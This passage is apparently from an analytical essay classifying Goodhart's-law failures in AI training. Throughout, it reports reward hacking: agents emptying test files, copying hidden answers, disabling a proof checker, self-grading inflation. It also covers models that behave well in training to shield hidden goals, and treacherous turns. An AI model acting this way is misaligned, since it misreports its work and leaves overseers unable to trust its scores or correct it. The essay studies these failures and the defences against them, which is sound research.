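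The criterion can be tested by checking whether selection pushes the expected goal below its starting level. If the error is independent of G, this can't happen, because an option with a higher G always has at least as good a chance of passing any threshold on M. Selection can still waste effort, but a fall below the starting level implies that the error depends on G. The best-of-n formula goes below zero once d exceeds α/β, so if it holds that far, independent noise can't be the whole explanation. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of G, but its tail is heaviest where G is worst. Selecting hard for M then drives the expected goal toward minus infinity.

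But a failure that involves dependence between the error and the goal can still look like selecting for noise. Suppose G is normal with variance 1. The error in M is normal with variance 4 when G lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so M measures the best options perfectly. With independent noise of variance 4, the expected goal would be M/5 and would grow without limit. Here, as M increases, the expected goal ends up no higher than 1, because nearly all the very high scores come from mediocre options with large errors. Kwa and colleagues use this example to show that an unbiased, light-tailed error does not guarantee a good outcome. The failure is extremal by the independence criterion, but it consists entirely of selecting for noise among ordinary options.

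The criterion may also mean that few real cases are regressional. One critic of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* doubts that independent error is a realistic model of the failures that worry people. A smiling face usually indicates a happy person, but it wouldn't in a world with far more artificial faces than real ones. Likewise, an expert's opinion is good evidence of a proposal's quality unless the proposal contains manipulation clever enough to fool the expert. In both cases the error grows because of what the optimizer has done, not by chance.

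### A fall without noise

G can also rise and then fall when the reward contains no noise. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied small artificial environments, including grids and branching trees. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, used one as G and mixed it with the other to make a series of proxies. In 19.3% of 30,400 experiments, G fell after an initial rise as they optimized M harder.

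The paper's explanation is geometric. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps weighted less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a many-dimensional space, and the points that policies can reach form a solid with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in that direction. Training moves the point in the direction of M, so G rises at first if the point starts inside the solid and the directions of M and G are less than 90 degrees apart. When the point reaches a face, training can only slide it along that face in whatever direction still raises M, which may lower G.

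In a simplified version, a cleaning robot earns one point for each room it cleans and one for each pass over the hall carpet. The designer values a clean room at two points but loses half a point for each pass, because passes wear out the carpet. With y rooms and x passes, the robot's reward is M = x + y and the value to the designer is G = 2y − x/2. Training increases x and y at the same rate until the robot has cleaned all ten rooms, when M = 20 and G = 15. After that, only x can grow. At 30 passes, M has risen to 40 and G has fallen to 5.

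There is no random error here, so the failure is not regressional. Both formulas also hold exactly throughout, so it is not obviously extremal. The change was in which combinations of rooms and passes the robot could still reach. A standard illustration of the extremal variant also depends on which combinations are possible. M and G are correlated, but only combinations inside a circle around zero can occur. Moderate selection for M finds points that are high on both, while the highest possible M lies at the edge of the circle, where G is zero. The extremal label therefore fits Karwowski and colleagues' result if running out of good options counts as leaving the familiar range.

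In their account, a fall becomes less likely as the angle between M and G shrinks, and more likely as optimization gets stronger. They also derived a rule for stopping early, which prevented every fall in their experiments but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average.

### A familiar range that moves

All these ways of drawing the line depend on what range counts as familiar. For a basketball scout, it can be the players they have already watched. In reinforcement learning, it could be the answers used to train the reward model, the answers the starting policy tends to give, or the latest batch of answers, which changes with every update.

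Suppose a reward model learned from answers with scores between −2 and 2. The policy starts with an average score of 0, its answers vary by about 1 either way, and each update raises the average by 0.2. Each update looks regressional compared with the previous batch, because the batches are much alike and the update only favors the better-scoring answers within a familiar range. After 30 updates, however, the average is 6, three times the highest score in the reward model's training data, so the run as a whole is extremal relative to that data.

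Common training methods work much like this. Proximal Policy Optimization, used in the OpenAI experiments, discourages large departures from a recent version of the policy rather than from the original. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that without a further penalty, the KL divergence from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

The designers can move the range as well, by retraining the reward model on the policy's new answers. If they split a run of length d into k equal rounds with a fresh reward model for each, and α and β stay the same, the formula for reinforcement learning becomes

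G(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining reduces the loss from β but doesn't change α. This fits the paper's interpretation, since new data can make strange answers familiar but can't remove ordinary noise. However, the formula follows from the assumptions, and the paper doesn't report an experiment that tests it.

In best-of-n sampling the policy stays fixed, so the starting policy wrote every selected answer, and the researchers trained the reward models on answers from that policy too. The gold score still rose and then fell, so the fall doesn't require a policy that has learned to do something new. The best of 60,000 answers is unusual, but whether it lies at the edge of the familiar range or outside it depends on where one puts the cutoff. Demski and Garrabrant say that "typical" outputs avoid extremal Goodhart and that optimizing too hard leads away from them, but this doesn't specify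 a cutoff.

The range can also move after training. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that developers usually test an algorithm on fixed data, whereas a deployed algorithm can change the data it encounters. For example, a recommender system may alter its users' tastes. They simulated a recommender and drew 100,000 possible settings for it, using a measure that underestimated how strongly past recommendations shape users' preferences. The measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The simulation showed that a large failure does not require an extreme score. The setting that scored highest on the measure scored only 8% higher than the best setting for the goal, but it achieved less than 2% as much of the goal.

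### Is the regressional variant Goodhart's law at all?

Some critics would avoid the boundary problem by dropping the regressional variant, on the grounds that the correlation between height and ability doesn't collapse when a basketball team drafts by height. On this view, the variant is just the observation that people can't perfectly optimize what they can't perfectly measure. A narrower definition of Goodhart's law would cover only failures that go beyond this unavoidable error.

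One reply is that M and G correlate more weakly among the selected options, but restricting almost any pair of correlated quantities to a narrow range weakens their correlation. In the normal example with equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 overall, about 0.30 among the top 1% of scores and a little under 0.2 among the top one in a million.

A better reply is that the critics assume G keeps rising with M, which is true of normal noise but not of heavy-tailed Cauchy noise. With Cauchy noise, a designer who raises M from 2.5 to 10 loses most of the earlier gain in G. If the regressional variant were dropped, this failure would have to be classified elsewhere in the scheme.

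Even with Cauchy noise, selecting for M does not change the relation between M and G. The expected goal at M = 10 is 0.2 whether or not anyone selects for M, and only the observer's guess is wrong. A critic could object that this shouldn't count as Goodhart's law, but many extremal failures also leave the relation unchanged. In Manheim and Garrabrant's threshold rule, for example, selection changes neither of the two formulas. If Goodhart's law required optimization to alter the relation, much of the extremal variant would also have to be excluded, leaving mainly the causal and adversarial variants, which are closer to the central bank that spoils a pattern by relying on it. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that their categories "do not match what was originally discussed", and they keep the regressional variant as the most fundamental because no inexact measure can avoid it.

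## When does a policy intervene on the proxy, and when does it merely score high on it?

Extremal and causal failures look alike in the results because in both, the proxy M is high and the goal G is not. An extremal failure comes from picking a case where M is high, while a causal failure comes from acting to raise M. A policy blurs this difference because training selects the policy, which then acts on its environment.

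### The sampling test

*Goodhart Taxonomy* tests for causal failure by picking a skilled basketball player at random instead of training one. The same test should distinguish a policy that intervenes on the proxy from one that merely scores high on it, because only causal failures disappear under sampling. It compares E[G | M = m], the average value of the goal G among cases where the proxy M happens to equal m, with E[G | do(M = m)], the average when somebody sets M to m. If the first is high and the second is not, the failure is causal.

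Suppose a coding agent makes 1,000 attempts at fixing bugs without tampering with the tests. The tests pass in 500 of them, and 475 of those are real repairs. Among the 500 that fail, 25 are real repairs that a faulty test rejected. A passing attempt picked at random therefore works 95% of the time. Now suppose the agent makes the same attempts but empties the test file at the end of each one. All 1,000 pass, but only 500 of the programs work. The failure is causal because intervening on the tests lowers the share of passing programs that work from 95% to 50%.

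The designer, however, edits no tests and only chooses among policies. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates edit the tests and always pass, while the rest pass between 40% and 80% of the time. If the designer keeps the ten with the highest M, all ten will be policies that edit the tests. The failure occurs even though the designer only sampled, so by the same criterion it is not causal, and the natural label would be extremal.

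The answers differ because the test requires sampling from a population but doesn't specify which one. Sampling from honest attempts is safe because none of them pass by editing the tests, but the 1,000 candidate policies include some that do. In reinforcement learning, the population also changes during training. Suppose 1% of attempts edit the tests and always pass. On a task where honest attempts succeed 10% of the time, edits account for about 9% of the passes. On one where they succeed once in 1,000 times, edits account for about 91%. The algorithm reinforces only attempts that pass, so on the harder task it mostly reinforces editing.

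Garrabrant argues that causal failures can't arise when someone chooses among algorithms by their scores on some test inputs, hoping to find one that performs well on random inputs. His reason is that choosing an algorithm doesn't affect its performance. The argument works for an algorithm that only receives inputs and returns outputs, but a coding agent may run commands on the machine that holds the test. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) notes that agents can earn full marks by patching the program that checks their work, and that some have retrieved answers from the version history of SWE-bench, a public coding benchmark. Choosing among such agents still doesn't affect their performance, but the agents can change their own scores.

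Garrabrant also thought in 2017 that AI systems could easily avoid causal failures in environments where they can arise. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, a follow-up to the 2018 paper, argued instead that causal mistakes are hard to avoid once a system can act freely on a complicated world. It suggested that these mistakes had not yet appeared because people chose which actions a system could take and because test worlds were too simple. It predicted that they would appear at full deployment and not in limited tests.

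The essay was right about the cause but wrong about the timing. Coding agents run into the problem during training, because their training environments are now real software projects. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports an audit of such environments. In 14 of them, developers had to fix problems such as solutions the agent could find or graders that relied on files the agent could change.

### Three places to intervene

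Manheim and Garrabrant divide the causal variant by where the intervention occurs. It can occur at a shared cause of the proxy M and the goal G, such as a coding agent's programming skill X, which helps it pass tests and makes its code more useful. Let M = X + e₁ and G = X + e₂, where X, e₁ and e₂ are independent and each has variance 1. Across agents of differing skill, M and G have a correlation of 0.5. If training brings every candidate to the same high skill, X no longer varies and the correlation falls to zero. M and G have both risen, so no harm has been done yet, but further selection on M favors only quirks of the tests.

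This type is the hardest to separate from the extremal variant. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, the result resembles extremal Goodhart if the regulator selects cases with a particular X instead of setting X. Training does some of both. It samples attempts and favors the good ones, but it favors them by changing the policy's parameters, which creates skill that no earlier candidate had.

A policy can also intervene on an intermediate step between G and M. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand trained to grasp an object using human feedback. A successful grasp changes the camera image, the image changes the person's judgment, and the judgment determines the reward. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which changed the image without a grasp and fooled the person watching.

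An agent can also intervene on the proxy without deceiving a sensor. *BenchShield* (2026), which examines cheating in agent tests, describes a task in which an agent had to work out which telecom records refer to the same entity. The agent downloaded the hidden answers and submitted groupings based on them. The groupings were correct and passed all ten checks, but the designer presumably wanted an agent with the skill to find them itself. That skill normally leads to correct groupings, which lead to a high score, but this agent got the groupings from the answers.

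The most direct intervention on a proxy is metric manipulation. Africa and Ting (2025) set up a minimal case in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* They trained two small language models to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and received that grade as its reward. In another, it still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy, so the two conditions differed only in whether the grade controlled the reward.

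On summarization, one of the self-rewarding models reached a reward of about 0.95 with an accuracy of about 0.05. A model that received outside rewards and did no self-grading had a reward and an accuracy of about 0.20 each. Self-assigned grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they controlled the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. Control over the reward therefore made the inflation much worse, but more than half of it occurred without that control.

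Africa and Ting also prove that tampering is the best policy whenever it reliably yields more reward than honest actions. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, a tampering action is always available and always yields 1, and no honest action yields more than r on average, where r is below 1. With a discount factor of γ, tampering forever is worth 1 + γ/(1 − γ). An honest step followed by the best possible future is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Tampering is therefore worth at least 1 − r more for any γ, though training may not find that policy.

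### Gaming as extremal, tampering as causal

One proposal from AI safety research classifies failures by the gaps between four specifications of the task. The ideal specification is what the designer wants. The model specification is the best reward function the chosen formalism can express, the design specification is the reward function the designer chose, and the implementation specification is the code that runs. A gap between ideal and model is regressional, a gap between model and design is extremal, and a gap between design and implementation is causal. On this view, specification gaming is extremal because the agent exploits the reward function as designed, while tampering is causal because the agent exploits the function's implementation.

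The usual example of gaming comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the game CoastRunners, boats race around a course and earn points by hitting targets along the way. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced. Its agent found a lagoon where it circled, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more on average than human players. Following the course was only a local maximum of the score, and the agent found a higher one that the designers had not considered.

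The proposal's example of tampering is Rocks and Diamonds, a small grid world from Everitt and colleagues. The designer wants the agent to push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The reward at each step is

M = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area),

where a and b are each either 1 or −1. The intended values are a = 1 and b = −1. But the agent can switch either value by walking onto a particular tile, and the best policy for maximizing reward sets both to 1 and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, the agent receives 3 points per step, while the intended formula would give −1.

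The causal graph for this hack has two arrows pointing at M. One comes from G, because delivering diamonds affects the reward. The other comes from a separate variable W, here the pair of settings a and b. The agent raises M by changing W, without changing G. In other cases, W could be the feedback that trains a reward model or the settings of a sensor.

The sampling test supports calling the boat's behavior extremal only because the boat scored higher than any boat could by completing the course normally. Games with a score that high include no normal races, so sampling them doesn't remove the failure. If the boat had circled clumsily and earned an ordinary score, human games with the same score would have been mostly proper races, and the circling would have counted as causal under the test.

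Çağatan and Zhao (2026) observed something like this clumsy version in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, where they gave language models a text version of a simple boat race on a grid. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a reward tile and averaged a reward of 9.43, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged 24.07. The prompts didn't mention the objective or the rewards, so the loop may reflect confusion more than exploitation. Either way, the loop did not involve an extreme value of M.

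Pass-or-fail rewards raise the same difficulty, since an agent scores 1 whether it passes the tests honestly or edits them so that it passes. Editing the tests can count as extremal Goodhart only if "extreme" refers to an unusual situation rather than an unusually high score.

### Where the environment ends

When we distinguish gaming from tampering, we assume we know which parts of the world belong to the reward process. Everitt and colleagues make this assumption explicit with causal influence diagrams, in which squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent the rewards it maximizes, and circles represent everything else. Solid arrows show causal influence, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it makes a decision. The agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. Because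 an arrow only means that one thing may affect another, a diagram can rule out an incentive to tamper but can't prove that one exists.

In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent's actions can affect the reward both through the positions of the stones and through the settings a and b. The designer wants the agent to affect it only through the stones.

But we can also draw the diagram with a single path. The standard model of reinforcement learning, called a Markov decision process, consists of states, actions and a fixed rule that assigns a reward to each state. We can include a and b in the state, alongside the positions of the stones. The reward is then a formula with four inputs (a, b, the number of diamonds and the number of rocks), and no action changes the formula. An agent that switches the settings and collects rocks has reached a state with a high reward, much as the boat did. The hack is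 therefore gaming, and so extremal, whereas if we treat a and b as the reward function, the same steps are tampering, and so causal.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that tampering with the reward function "cannot be determined in a standard MDP". Whether an action counts as tampering depends on interpreting certain tiles as a reward function, and on what the designer assumed about the agent's behavior. Africa and Ting's formal definition has the same limitation. They call an action task-focused if it affects what the reward mechanism observes only by changing the state of the world. If the state includes the test file, emptying that file is task-focused.

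Sensor tampering is even harder to classify. A robot changes what its camera sees both when it turns its head and when it tapes a picture over the lens. Everitt and colleagues count a change as tampering only if it takes the relation between the camera's input and the relevant facts outside the designer's intended range. They also describe this kind of tampering as a kind of gaming, because the reward function works normally but receives false information. Under the proposal, sensor tampering would then be both causal and extremal.

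Agents may face the same ambiguity. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an advanced agent that tries to work out what its rewards are for. If people send a reward because something in the world pleased them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward pleased them. Every reward the agent has received fits both explanations, so its observations can't refute this conclusion. An agent that reached it would have an incentive to take control of the reward.

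A physical barrier could perhaps settle where the environment ends, since it is then natural to say that the environment ends where the agent's access does. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* proposes copying only the expected output files to a fresh machine and grading them there, so that the agent can't alter the tests or the software they rely on. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) adds a tamper-resistant record, in which a program beyond the agent's reach signs each action as it happens, and the reward depends only on evidence that the agent can't write.

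Even when the grader runs separately from the agent, a hack can reach it inside a legitimate submission. *BenchShield* describes an agent that had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a small core program checks every proof. The agent submitted a file with a setting that turned off this check, followed by an invalid proof, and the grader awarded it full marks. We could accurately describe the file either as an unusual proof that scored high or as an instruction that changed the grader.

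The distinction is blurrier when the grader is a person. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) contrasts a "Goodhart regime", in which the agent shifts effort toward whatever a fixed evaluator measures, with a "Campbell regime", in which it makes the evaluator less effective. The agent can do this without touching the evaluator's code, by producing work that is harder to assess. The paper presents its account of the second regime as conjecture. Suppose an agent submits a 5,000-line patch to hide a mistake. The patch exploits an existing blind spot if the reviewer is a frozen reward model, but if the reviewer is a person who gets tired and stops reading, it also changes the reviewer.

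Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a system that directs traffic according to its users' preferences. It can give people good directions or nudge them toward destinations that are easier to reach. Both earn high reward, and Krakovna and colleagues see no clear distinction here between satisfying preferences and influencing them.

### How much optimization a causal failure needs

Some researchers separate the variants by how much optimization they require. Someone who wants as much water as possible in a cup may keep pouring until it overflows, which is an extremal failure. They may also move the cup to catch more water and break it against a wall, which is a causal failure and can happen on the first move. Likewise, a coding agent can empty a test file with one command.

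A causal failure doesn't require a false belief. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a regulator may fully understand how wind speed relates to power and still disrupt that relationship by building so many windmills that they slow the wind. But *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* calls causal Goodhart "always a mistake of understanding". Both views can be right about a coding agent that edits its tests, because the designer misjudged what the agent could access, while the agent's commands worked exactly as they should.

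The amount of optimization is still an unreliable guide to the variant. In another of Çağatan and Zhao's grid worlds, the agent should water tomatoes, but a bucket makes every tomato look watered. Without training on the task, GPT-5-mini averaged a visible reward of 13.26 and a true score of 3.41. This looks like a causal failure that needed little optimization. The loop in the boat race also appeared without training on the task, but the proposal would class it as extremal. The amount also depends on whether we count optimization by the policy or by the training algorithm. The policy can empty a file with one command, but the training algorithm may need to sample thousands of attempts before one of them does so.

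### Choosing a proxy as causal inference

Some recent work treats choosing a proxy that will survive optimization as a problem of causal inference. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that even if M and G are correlated in some reference data, the policy with the highest expected M need not have the highest expected G, because those expectations depend on what each policy brings about. In the earlier example, passing tests and working code had a correlation of 0.9 across 1,000 honest attempts, but that correlation didn't show what would happen under a policy that empties the test file. The paper concludes that designers need to validate a proxy under the interventions it will guide.

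In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi find that a model that learns without taking causal structure into account can end up with a proxy misaligned with the goal. They distinguish three causal structures, the most familiar of which is a hidden common cause.

A causal approach can also make the causal variant much broader. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classifies a reward model's bias toward long, confident or heavily formatted answers as a causal failure, because the reward model has learned only a correlation. The proposal based on specification levels would call the same failure extremal, because the agent does not interfere with the reward process. However, the paper's causal graph is too simple, because it has no path from the model's response to the person's true preference, which means no response could be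 better than another. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) notes more generally that influence diagrams show an agent's incentives only once somebody has supplied the causal graph.

*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a conference talk, proposes looking instead at whether improvements in M come with matching improvements in G. It compares this relationship to the Watt governor, which keeps adjusting a steam engine's supply to match demand. Optimizing a proxy is useful only as long as the improvements match. In training, a designer could test this by measuring G directly on a small sample after each large gain in M. The test would work equally well for a circling boat and an emptied test file, and the designer wouldn't have to decide where the environment ends. However, it requires a way of measuring G that the policy can't also influence.

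## Does a policy that games its own reward count as an adversary?

Suppose a teacher raises a pupil's grade although the pupil has learned nothing. In a footnote, Manheim and Garrabrant classify this act differently depending on the teacher's role. The failure is causal if the teacher is the regulator, who uses grades to track learning. It is adversarial if a school district sets teachers' pay by their pupils' grades, because the district is then the regulator and the teacher is an agent with other goals.

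A coding agent that edits its tests is in roughly the same position as the paid teacher, because someone else chose the measure and relies on it. But the teacher wanted money before the district offered it, while the agent's dispositions come partly or wholly from the training that rewarded it. It is therefore unclear whether the agent has goals of its own that could make it an adversary.

### The adversarial subtypes

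Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial failures by where the agent's motive comes from. In some cases the agent already has goals that the regulator doesn't know about or isn't wary enough of. In others, which they call cobra effects, the regulator offers an incentive and relies on agents to do the work.

The term adversarial misalignment describes cases where an agent applies its own selection, knowing that the regulator will later select on the proxy M. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of electricity grids that set prices with a known optimization method. Someone who owns power plants can time maintenance to move prices in their own favor, as Enron legally did.

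Campbell's law is a special case. The social scientist Donald Campbell warned that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more others will corrupt it. In the model, the regulator's measure is M = G + X, where X is an error. The agent has a goal W and selects for W × X. If X averages zero and is independent of W, this product is uncorrelated with W, so maximizing it seems useless to the agent.

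Suppose a supplier has four equally common kinds of product, all equally useful to the buyer. Half are profitable for the supplier (W = 1) and half lose money (W = −1). Independently of that, half have a glossy brochure that adds a point to the buyer's score (X = 1), and half have a dull one that subtracts a point (X = −1). The supplier offers only products where W × X = 1, which are the profitable ones with glossy brochures and the unprofitable ones with dull brochures. Half of these lose money, so the range doesn't look rigged. But the buyer picks the product with the highest score, which has a glossy brochure and is therefore profitable for the supplier.

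A policy could in principle do the same kind of thing to its training algorithm. For example, a model with the goal of preserving its habit of flattering users might solve hard problems only in attempts where it also flatters. The algorithm would then reinforce flattery along with problem solving, even if the grader ignored flattery.

The cobra effect is named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India. In the story, British authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill, and the country ended up with more cobras than before. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a normal cobra effect. The agent changes a cause of the metric M that the regulator had ignored or treated as fixed, in this case the number of snakes born in captivity. This is the causal variant, carried out by the agent instead of the regulator.

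In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent responds to the incentive only by selecting, which worsens a regressional failure or produces an extremal one. For example, hunters who breed no snakes might bring in only young ones that are easy to catch, most of which would have died anyway. The count of dead cobras goes up, but the danger to the public hardly changes.

### The cobra equation applied to training

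Manheim and Garrabrant use the same equation for both cobra effects. If W₀ is what the agent wanted before the incentive and W₁ is what it wants afterwards, then

W₁ = W₀ + M.

Suppose the bounty is worth 10 units of effort to a villager, hunting a wild cobra takes 6 units, and breeding one takes 2. Hunting nets 4 and breeding nets 8, so the villager breeds. If the villager also cares about the neighbors' safety and counts each bred snake as a loss of 7, breeding nets only 1, so the villager hunts. In this example, the villager's old goal of keeping the neighbors safe protects the regulator, and the bounty creates the problem.

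In reward training, the designer is the regulator, the policy is the agent and the reward is the bounty. A language model that goes into reinforcement learning has already learned from human writing and often from examples of good conduct, so its W₀ might include some reluctance to tamper with tests. Let p be the strength of this reluctance, q the chance that an honest repair passes, and λ the weight that training has given to reward. Editing the tests always passes and is worth λ − p, while an honest attempt is worth λq. The agent therefore edits the tests when

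λ(1 − q) > p.

With p = 2, an agent whose honest repairs pass 90% of the time starts editing only when λ exceeds 20. If its repairs pass 10% of the time, it starts when λ exceeds about 2.2. The same agent could make honest repairs on easy tasks and cheat on hard ones without any change in its objective.

Unlike a bounty, which leaves the villager's concern for the neighbors unchanged, training alters the same parameters that hold the policy's reluctance, so it may reduce p as well as outweigh it. The equation also assumes that the agent comes to want the reward. If updates only strengthen habits, as *Reward is not the optimization target* argues they usually do, there may be no λ, and the agent may edit tests without weighing anything.

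The equation gives its oddest result, W₁ = M, for a policy that starts from random parameters and so has no W₀. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute normal cobra effects to "incompletely aligned goals", but this policy's goal matches the regulator's measure exactly. It still seems right to count the case as a cobra effect, because a villager who wanted only bounties would breed snakes even more readily than one who had other concerns.

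### Does wanting the reward make an agent an adversary?

The 2018 definition of the adversarial variant requires an agent "with different goals than the regulator". Read broadly, this covers any policy whose goal is M instead of G. In every reward hack, M and G diverge and the policy follows M. If following M is enough to make it the policy's goal, then every reward hack is adversarial, and calling one adversarial adds no information.

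On a narrower reading, an agent is an adversary only if, like the teacher, it had a separate goal before anyone rewarded it. A game-playing program that starts from random parameters could then never be an adversary, even if it later learned to deceive its designers.

When Garrabrant first described the adversarial variant in 2017, one of his examples was the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goal once it is strong enough. Here G is always doing what people want, M is doing what people want in training, when the AI lacks the power to take over, and W is whatever the AI would do with the universe. The example doesn't require the AI to have had W before training. Another example was a system that predicts the future by trusting whichever hypotheses have been accurate so far. A hypothesis could predict well for a while in order to influence the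 world with its later predictions. So the category already included adversaries produced by the regulator's own search.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that adversaries matter even to someone who builds a helper from scratch, because a large and varied enough space of candidates is bound to contain some that carry out adversarial strategies. A strong search may then find one that nobody put there. Weak optimization rarely reveals this, they argue, because an adversary has a motive to wait until testing is over, and an adversary that the search produces won't exist until the search is powerful enough.

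This suggests a broader reading, in which the agent's goal must exist before the agent exploits the proxy, but not necessarily before training. Suppose a policy starts with no goal, acquires a stable one after 5,000 updates, and after 8,000 begins to choose its behavior so that later updates won't change that goal. It is reasonable to call the policy an adversary from about the 8,000th update, even though training produced the goal. In practice there may be no clear starting point, because goals and the ability to plan for them probably develop gradually.

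The broad reading is harder to fix, because M might be some policies' only goal. Garrabrant's 2017 model helps a little by requiring that W compete with G for common resources and that the agent know the regulator is optimizing M. There is separate evidence on whether current models know this. On an easy bug, repairing the program gives the designer working software and the agent its reward, so the two goals compete little, but they conflict on a bug the agent can't fix. A reward-seeking agent would then be an adversary on some tasks and a good helper on others.

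That may be an acceptable answer, but "adversary" then describes a situation more than an agent. In everyday use, the word suggests someone who remains an opponent from one task to the next.

### Three definitions in use

Researchers who apply the adversarial variant to AI have dealt with this question in at least three ways. One proposal, which sorts failures by the gaps between different specifications of the task, still requires a separate goal, so a failure is adversarial if the agent has a different goal W and exploits the proxy to pursue it. The variant does not belong to one particular gap in this proposal, because an adversary can use any of them.

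*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* classifies a policy as an adversary based only on whether it actively manipulates the proxy. In 2022, the paper described its own models as too weak to do this and warned that its curves might break down for sufficiently capable models. One of its results is consistent with that description, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters opened almost the same gap between M and G, and a more capable policy might be expected to manipulate a reward model better. Two sizes are limited evidence, however. Coding agents now rewrite the tests that score them, so weakness is no longer a general reason to set aside the adversarial variant.

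*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) uses a similar definition, in which an optimizer "actively exploits" the gap between proxy and goal. The paper applies it to Terminal-Wrench, a collection of records of AI agents working on command-line tasks. It classes an agent as adversarial if the agent reads the source code of the program that checks its work and extracts the expected outputs. But it classes hollow implementations, in which an agent submits an empty shell of a program to pass a check, as extremal. These account for 2,243 of the records. An agent that does this seems to exploit the gap as actively as one that looks up the answers.

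The people who built the collection had added text to the prompts asking the agents to hack, so an agent that produced one of these hacks by reading the checker's source was following instructions. It exploited the proxy, but that isn't evidence that it had a goal opposed to the person instructing it. Belenky and colleagues stretch the term further by saying that the training signal acts as the adversary when training makes a chatbot too agreeable. A training signal has no goals, so "adversarial" here means only that something pushed the model in the wrong direction.

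It can also be hard to tell active exploitation from ordinary work from an agent's actions alone. Belenky and colleagues trained one detector on full records and another on records without the agents' written reasoning, which left only the task, commands and outputs. With each set to raise false alarms on 5% of honest records, the first caught 83% of the hacks and the second caught 23%. Searching for the checking program was a strong sign of a hack, but many of the hacks the second detector missed consisted mostly of listing and reading files, which honest agents do too.

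Manheim separates failures by whether they involve one agent or several. He defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent that could have done well does badly because of what other agents do, even if none of them is malicious. He classes the well-known cases of specification gaming as single-agent failures. These include a simulated robot that moved a table instead of the object on it, and a program that returned an empty list because an empty list counts as sorted. Another program deleted the file that contained the target output, which closely resembles a coding agent tampering with its tests.

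We can compare the definitions on three cases: the boat in CoastRunners that circled a lagoon for points, a coding agent that edits its tests, and a model that does good work throughout training to keep the algorithm from changing some other goal the model has.

| Case | A separate goal served by exploiting M | Active manipulation of M | Harm from another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat that circles for points | No | No, if using the score as built is not manipulation | No |
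| Coding agent that edits its tests | Only if a high score serves some further goal | Yes | No, unless the designer and the coding agent count as two agents |
| Model that behaves well to protect another goal | Yes | Doubtful, since it leaves the grader alone | No, unless the designer and the model count as two agents |

All three definitions can be read to exclude the boat as an adversary. It started with no goals, it did not alter the scoring, and no other agent was responsible. But the wording used by Belenky and colleagues might include it, because a boat that repeatedly hits the same three targets is actively exploiting a gap.

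The definitions conflict on whether the coding agent is an adversary. It clearly manipulates the proxy, but we would need to know why it does so to say whether it has a separate goal. It might edit tests out of habit, because it wants the reward, or because a high score will help it get deployed. Only the last of these clearly involves using M to get something else. Krakovna and colleagues compare specification gaming to a student copying another student's homework. This comparison makes the agent's motive look more obvious than it is, because we assume the student wants a good grade and a free evening, and we can't assume anything similar about the agent.

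The model that protects another goal is nearly the opposite case. It most clearly has a separate goal, and it closely resembles Garrabrant's treacherous turn. But it earns its reward legitimately, and an inspector who checked its training work would find nothing wrong. One could say that it manipulates the proxy by making good scores uninformative about its later behavior, though this is a much looser sense of manipulation than rewriting a test file.

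So an agent can meet the separate-goal definition without meeting the manipulation definition, and vice versa. A coding agent that habitually edits tests meets only the manipulation definition, and an agent that does honest work while waiting to pursue a goal of its own may meet only the separate-goal definition. Ruling out adversarial Goodhart under one definition therefore does little to rule it out under the other. The separate-goal definition is closer to the original variant. The manipulation definition is easier to apply because it doesn't require evidence about motives, but it overlaps heavily with what is already called reward tampering.

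### How many agents are there?

The answers in the last column of the table depend on whether the policy and the designer count as two agents. Manheim lists five ways in which several agents can produce a failure:

- In accidental steering, agents together push a system past a limit that none of them would have crossed alone. For example, a fish stock that collapses when the catch exceeds 100 tons can survive any one of three fleets that take 40 tons each, but not all three. Manheim also mentions two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until a biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.
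- In a coordination failure, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. Research groups may spend so much on competing for grants that they have less left for research.
- In adversarial optimization, an opponent looks for cases that the victim's model handles badly, as when a chess engine picks the openings its opponent plays worst.
- In input spoofing and filtering, an opponent feeds the victim false evidence or hides true evidence. Fake product reviews are an example.
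- In goal co-option, an opponent gains control of something the victim runs on, and changes its reward function, its scoring labels or its output.

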